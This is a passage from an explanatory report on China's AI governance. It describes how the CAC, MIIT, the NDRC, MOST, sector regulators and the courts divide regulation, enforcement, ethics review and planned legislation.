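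It also drafted technical requirements for recommendation algorithms in news and finance, and a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their right to choose, and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". By 2020 the alliance was offering an official evaluation and certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems. A think tank under another ministry had therefore worked with the industry on standards for recommendation algorithms before the CAC published its draft rules on them in August 2021.

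CAICT has evaluated AI products since 2018 and now tests large models on a platform named Fangsheng, whose database held 5.5 million test items in late 2024. The safety tests check a model's answers for gender bias, violent content, offences against "public order and morality", "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that the last two might reflect worries about losing control of AI. Companies probably take part largely because a good score helps to sell a product. The alliance also advises providers of generative AI on compliance. CAICT's tests are separate from the ones a provider must pass for its filing, but a company may well deal with MIIT's experts while it prepares to file with the CAC.

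### Two regulators and ByteDance

Before China had any rules on algorithms, several bodies were already punishing companies for what their algorithms did. The clearest early case is ByteDance, which owned the news app Toutiao and later created TikTok. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine in December 2016 that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. Within days, the *People's Daily* published a piece disagreeing with him.

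In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its social news channel with one that promoted the party's message. In April 2018 the CAC and the broadcasting regulator separately summoned representatives of Toutiao and the video app Kuaishou.

A few days later the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator then permanently banned another ByteDance app, Neihan Duanzi, which was used for sharing jokes and memes. Sheehan introduces this ban with "not to be outdone", which suggests rivalry more than coordination. Zhang apologised publicly and promised to align the company's algorithms with national values.

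The broadcasting regulator's penalty on Neihan Duanzi was the harsher one, since that app did not come back and Toutiao did. Both bodies already had powers over online content, so neither needed an AI rule.

### Campaigns and penalties since the AI rules

Enforcement has become somewhat more coordinated since then. In November 2024 the CAC, MIIT, MPS and SAMR, the four bodies that signed the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, began a joint campaign against abuses of algorithms on online platforms. Their targets included feeds that show people only more of the same, rigged trending lists, unfair treatment of delivery workers and higher prices for loyal customers. SAMR has an obvious interest in pricing, and the CAC in trending lists. Companies had to examine their own algorithms first, and local authorities then checked the results.

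The CAC also runs campaigns under its own name. In April 2025 it started one against the misuse of AI, with targets including face-swapping tools, unlabelled content and services that had not made the required filings. In the first phase, cyberspace offices acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts.

The police handle cases against individuals, often under criminal law. In 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man on suspicion of using ChatGPT to write false reports of a fatal train crash. The suspected offence was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which was a crime long before China had any AI rules.

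The largest fines on technology companies have also come from general laws. The recommendation rules cap fines at 100,000 yuan, which is negligible for a large platform. In 2021 SAMR fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan under the Anti-Monopoly Law for making merchants choose between it and its rivals. SAMR found that Alibaba had enforced this demand through its platform rules, data and algorithms. The CAC's fine on DiDi also came under general laws, those on cybersecurity and data. Which agency can impose the largest fine therefore depends on which law the company has broken.

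The CAC probably acts against AI services themselves more often than any other agency does. It receives the filings, so it knows who has not filed, and its local offices can impose penalties. This judgement is based on the campaigns the CAC announces rather than on a count of cases, because the agencies' counts are not comparable. The CAC's totals mix apps, posts and accounts, while a police case may concern one person and a SAMR case one company.

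## AI policy and rules led by other bodies

The CAC most clearly leads on AI services that the public can use. Other bodies lead on promoting the technology, reviewing the ethics of AI research, and AI in cars, hospitals and banks. Of these, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has the widest responsibilities.

### The NDRC as coordinator

Before 2023 the NDRC dealt with AI mainly by building the country's computing capacity. The launch of ChatGPT changed this, according to Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy. China's leaders were alarmed at how far the country had fallen behind the United States. They had spent 2020 to 2022 cracking down on technology companies and now wanted to encourage them again. They apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across departments.

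Nobody has published this assignment. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a cross-government working group, but could not confirm it. It is also unclear how well the coordination works. The assignment shows outwardly in the signatories of key regulations, where the NDRC has come second, after the lead agency, since mid-2023.

The NDRC's second place among the signatories is a weaker sign than it looks, because agencies that sign an AI rule after its lead author generally follow the order of the State Council's standard list of departments. That list begins with foreign affairs, defence and the NDRC. The foreign and defence ministries have not signed these rules, so the NDRC would come second on almost any rule it signed. The real change in 2023 was that the NDRC began signing AI rules, though it has not signed all of them. It signed the generative AI rules, the rules on human-like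 AI and the opinions on AI agents, but not the labelling rules of 2025.

The AI+ plan is better evidence because the NDRC's role in it is public. The State Council adopted the plan in 2025 to spread AI through the economy and put the NDRC in charge of carrying it out. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, NDRC officials set out their plans for this work up to 2030. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported that the NDRC will continue building national pilot bases for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. The bases are meant to pool computing power, models and data, and to speed up the writing of standards.

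The NDRC also works on international AI policy. In July 2026 it released a plan for international AI cooperation, and LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists shared standards and safety governance among the plan's eight initiatives. But the foreign ministry usually leads on diplomacy. It headed the Chinese delegation to the 2024 AI talks with the United States, and the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC also took part.

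None of this binds companies the way a filing rule does. The NDRC influences them through its say over funding and computing power, which may matter more than a filing to a company short of both.

### Data and AI safety

Two newer organisations have strengthened the NDRC's position. One is the National Data Administration, which China created under the NDRC in 2023 to turn data into a source of economic growth. Some of its powers came from the CAC, which had led data policy but concentrated on restricting how data was used. The CAC is still responsible for protecting personal information and controlling exports of important data. The new agency's first director had worked at the CAC, and Sheehan suggests that the appointment may have been a political compromise. The agency matters to AI developers mainly as a supplier of data. At the November press conference, one of its officials promised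 high-quality datasets and better data labelling.

The second organisation is the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2024, as the United States prepared the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese agencies competed to own it. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and MIIT's think tank, CAICT. The association launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025.

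The association is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC. Its members do important work on testing AI. It is unclear whether the association adds any power of its own, and it has no role in the filings required for a chatbot.

### Ethics review moves to MIIT

Ethics review is the clearest case of a national AI rule that the CAC did not lead. It began as MOST's project. In July 2021 the ministry published draft guidance on the ethics of science and technology. The general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final opinions in March 2022.

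Procedures for ethics reviews came next. AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) summarises an April 2023 draft that called for ethics committees across science and technology, including AI. Trial measures later that year made institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own work, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains.

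MIIT then took the lead on a version for AI alone. Public consultation began in August 2025 and the agencies adopted the measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. They became public at the beginning of April. (Sheehan's guide dates the final regulation to 2025, which was the year of the draft.) SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* names the ten bodies that issued it, in this order:

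1. MIIT
2. NDRC
3. Ministry of Education
4. MOST
5. Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
6. National Health Commission
7. People's Bank of China
8. CAC
9. Chinese Academy of Sciences
10. China Association for Science and Technology

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* shows that the CAC was listed second in the 2025 draft. Its drop to eighth place probably reflects protocol rather than a defeat, since the agencies after MIIT are listed in the usual official order. MIIT's position at the top is more informative, because MOST normally comes before it.

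The measures apply to universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies whose AI work could pose ethical risks, for instance to health, human dignity or public order. Each organisation must set up an ethics committee, normally of at least five people, with expertise in law and ethics as well as AI. An organisation that cannot do this may hire a qualified outside centre. The committee reviews each project before approving it and then checks on it, typically at least once a year.

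The authorities also organise a required second review by experts for projects involving systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health, systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, or highly autonomous systems where safety is at stake.

The CAC's filings also cover AI that can sway public opinion. The ethics measures therefore allow an exemption from the expert review for systems already covered by the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, provided that the procedures under those rules deal with ethics. A company's CAC filing for a public chatbot may meet much of what the ethics measures require. But the CAC's generative AI rules exclude systems that are not offered to the public, while the ethics measures cover research and development itself. A laboratory that trains a model only for its own research could therefore need an ethics review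 but no generative AI filing.

Enforcement is the weak point because the measures contain no penalties of their own. The authorities would have to punish a breach under other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law or the Science and Technology Progress Law. For now MIIT is building up the system through a pilot programme, which started in May 2026 and will set up review institutions, write at least five standards and collect cases of ethical risk in a database, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*.

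### What became of MOST

MOST lost the lead on ethics review after a reorganisation that formally raised its standing. In 2023 the party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and housed the commission's office in MOST, much as the CAC is the office of the commission for cyberspace. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the commission, and the MOST minister runs its office.

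MOST gave up some of its outlying work, such as agricultural technology, to concentrate on research strategy and planning. People there now compare it to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, though MOST is more involved in distributing funding. SESEC still describes it as the overall coordinator of science and technology governance. However, Sheehan finds it less involved in domestic AI regulation than before. Sheehan thought in 2023 that MOST might gain influence, but so far MIIT and the NDRC have gained more.

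### Cars, medical software and finance

The rules for AI in a particular industry usually come from the authority that already supervised the industry.

Self-driving cars are the most developed example. Several departments share the work, and the cyberspace offices have little visible role. Xiamen's 2026 draft rules for testing self-driving vehicles implement a national document that MIIT and other departments issued jointly in 2021. The city's industry bureau coordinates day-to-day work and checks that vehicles have the necessary national approvals. The transport bureau oversees trial services that carry passengers or goods. The traffic police deal with accidents and issue the temporary number plates that companies need to test cars on public roads.

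The police ministry drafted an amendment to the national Road Traffic Safety Law, and the version before the legislature in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The National Medical Products Administration, which SAMR oversees, regulates medical devices. Its 2021 guidance classifies AI medical software by what it does and how well proven its algorithm is. Software that uses a new, insufficiently proven algorithm to suggest a diagnosis falls into Class III, the highest risk class, and its maker must register it with the national agency before selling it.

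The National Financial Regulatory Administration regulates banks and insurers, and the central bank also has a role. The lawyer Li reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that financial regulators were still drafting guidelines on AI in the summer of 2026. One requirement is that a firm's risk control committee approve any high-risk use.

### A bank that uses someone else's model

Suppose a bank licenses a language model from a technology company. It wants one tool that helps loan officers to read applications, and a chatbot that answers customers' questions. If the guidelines take effect as Li describes them, and together with the CAC's existing rules, its duties would look roughly like this:

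| Duty | Tool for loan officers | Chatbot for customers | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk control committee approves the use | If high-risk | If high-risk | Financial regulators |
| No personal information as training data | Yes | Yes | Financial regulators |
| Controls over the system's whole life | Yes | Yes | Financial regulators |
| File or register with cyberspace offices | Unclear | Yes | CAC, and the financial guidelines |
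| Show users which model it runs on, with its filing or launch number | No | Yes | CAC |

For the chatbot, the lighter registration with the local cyberspace office is enough if the bank only calls a model that its developer has already filed.

Whether the loan officers' tool needs a filing is less clear. The CAC's generative AI rules do not apply to a system that a bank uses only internally, but Li also lists a duty to file "external model deployments" with the CAC. This could mean models that a bank offers to outsiders or models that it obtains from outside. The first meaning fits the existing rules better, and the duty would then only repeat the CAC's own rules. Under the second, the loan officers' tool would need a filing too, and the financial regulators would have extended the CAC's reach to systems that its generative AI rules do not cover.

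In both cases, a bank's compliance staff would have to satisfy the financial regulator about how the bank uses the model. For the chatbot, they would also have to satisfy the CAC about the service it offers the public, and neither approval replaces the other.

### What the courts add

A regulator can fine a company or take its product offline, but people who want compensation for harm usually have to sue. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 provisions on how judges should handle disputes about AI. The lawyer Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document. It sets out how courts across the country should apply existing statutes and carries a lot of weight in practice, though it creates no new law and is not a formal judicial interpretation.

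Its main choice is to make ordinary fault liability the default. Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the person who sues must generally show that the defendant was at fault. Courts need a statutory basis to presume fault, which would require the company to disprove it, or to hold the company liable regardless of fault. The court reasoned that stricter liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

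This favours AI companies, since outsiders will often struggle to show what went wrong inside a model. The opinion partly offsets this advantage. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what the company did to prevent harm, and whether it could have foreseen the risk. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement may have to produce its training records. A provider may have to pay for the damage if it receives proper notice that its service is violating someone's personality rights, such as their reputation or likeness, and fails to act promptly.

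The court acknowledged deep disagreement over whether AI-made content can have copyright and whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful, and it left both questions open.

The opinion covers accidents involving autonomous and driver-assisted vehicles, including those caused by both a defect and the driver's fault, as Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) reported. In a guiding case in February, the court had already held that a driver remains liable when using an assistance system, even after leaving the driver's seat, according to Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026).

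### The AI law that has not arrived

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). More than three years later, there is still no official draft.

Accounts of China's plans for AI legislation in 2025 differ slightly. Legal 500 reports that the legislature's 2025 plan included AI legislation, but China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* states that China removed a comprehensive law from the 2025 agenda in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules. Both could be right if the plan included AI legislation without promising a single comprehensive law.

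Officials have spoken more warmly of a comprehensive law in 2026:

- In March the legislature's chairman promised more research on AI-related legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026).
- In May the State Council's annual plan promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation. But China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, which translates the document, shows that this promise is in the preface. None of the listed bills is an AI law.
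- Later that month a vice-minister of justice said that the ministry, which handles legal affairs for the State Council, would speed up the work, as MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reported.
- On 3 November an NDRC official made a similar promise and described the planned law as basic and comprehensive, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

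Three days later the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it passed laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica. Its only decision specifically on AI was to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). An AI law therefore looks unlikely soon, though an official draft could appear at any time.

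The NDRC and the Justice Ministry, not the CAC, are speaking for the law in public. This fits Sheehan's account of the NDRC as coordinator, but does not show who is writing the text. The State Council's 2026 plan lists a narrower task for the CAC, which is to revise the regulations on internet information services with MIIT and the police ministry. A comprehensive law could finally name the authority responsible for AI, or divide the job among several, so each of these agencies has reason to care about the wording.

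### Bargaining or party control

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much Chinese agencies settle among themselves. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy policy in the 1980s and found that ministries of equal rank could not give each other orders, so they made policy through long bargaining. The view that the state is authoritarian but no single office can decide alone became known as "fragmented authoritarianism". Others think it describes Xi Jinping's China less well. Nis Grünberg and Katja Drinhausen of the Berlin think tank MERICS argued in 2019 that the party had been taking over decisions from the government.

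Evidence from AI policy supports the first view. Agencies competed to control the safety institute, which ended up as an association of existing bodies, as one would expect from a compromise. The National Data Administration took over powers from the CAC and was given a director who had previously worked at the CAC. The final rules on recommendation algorithms gave other agencies enforcement powers that the CAC's draft had reserved for cyberspace offices.

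There is also good evidence of tighter party control. The party put the offices of its commissions inside the CAC and MOST, and every ministry that regulates AI now reports to a party commission. If Sheehan's account is right, the NDRC got its coordinating role from the top leadership, not from a negotiation among equals. The same leaders decided after ChatGPT's release that China should ease the pressure on its technology companies.

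The two views conflict less if we distinguish setting political direction from working out the details of rules. Sheehan describes the bodies above the ministries as very important for political direction and approval, but not usually involved in working out what a rule requires. Party leaders could decide that China needed to catch up in AI and still leave the agencies to argue about training data and filings. This bargaining is hard to observe from outside, and Sheehan calls parts of the guide informed speculation.

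Tighter party control has not produced a single chain of command for AI. The CAC serves a commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, while MOST serves one under Ding Xuexiang. The NDRC has ties to Ding, the premier, and the vice-premier in charge of economic talks with the United States. If the CAC wanted a stricter rule than the NDRC could accept, each could turn to its own senior leaders.
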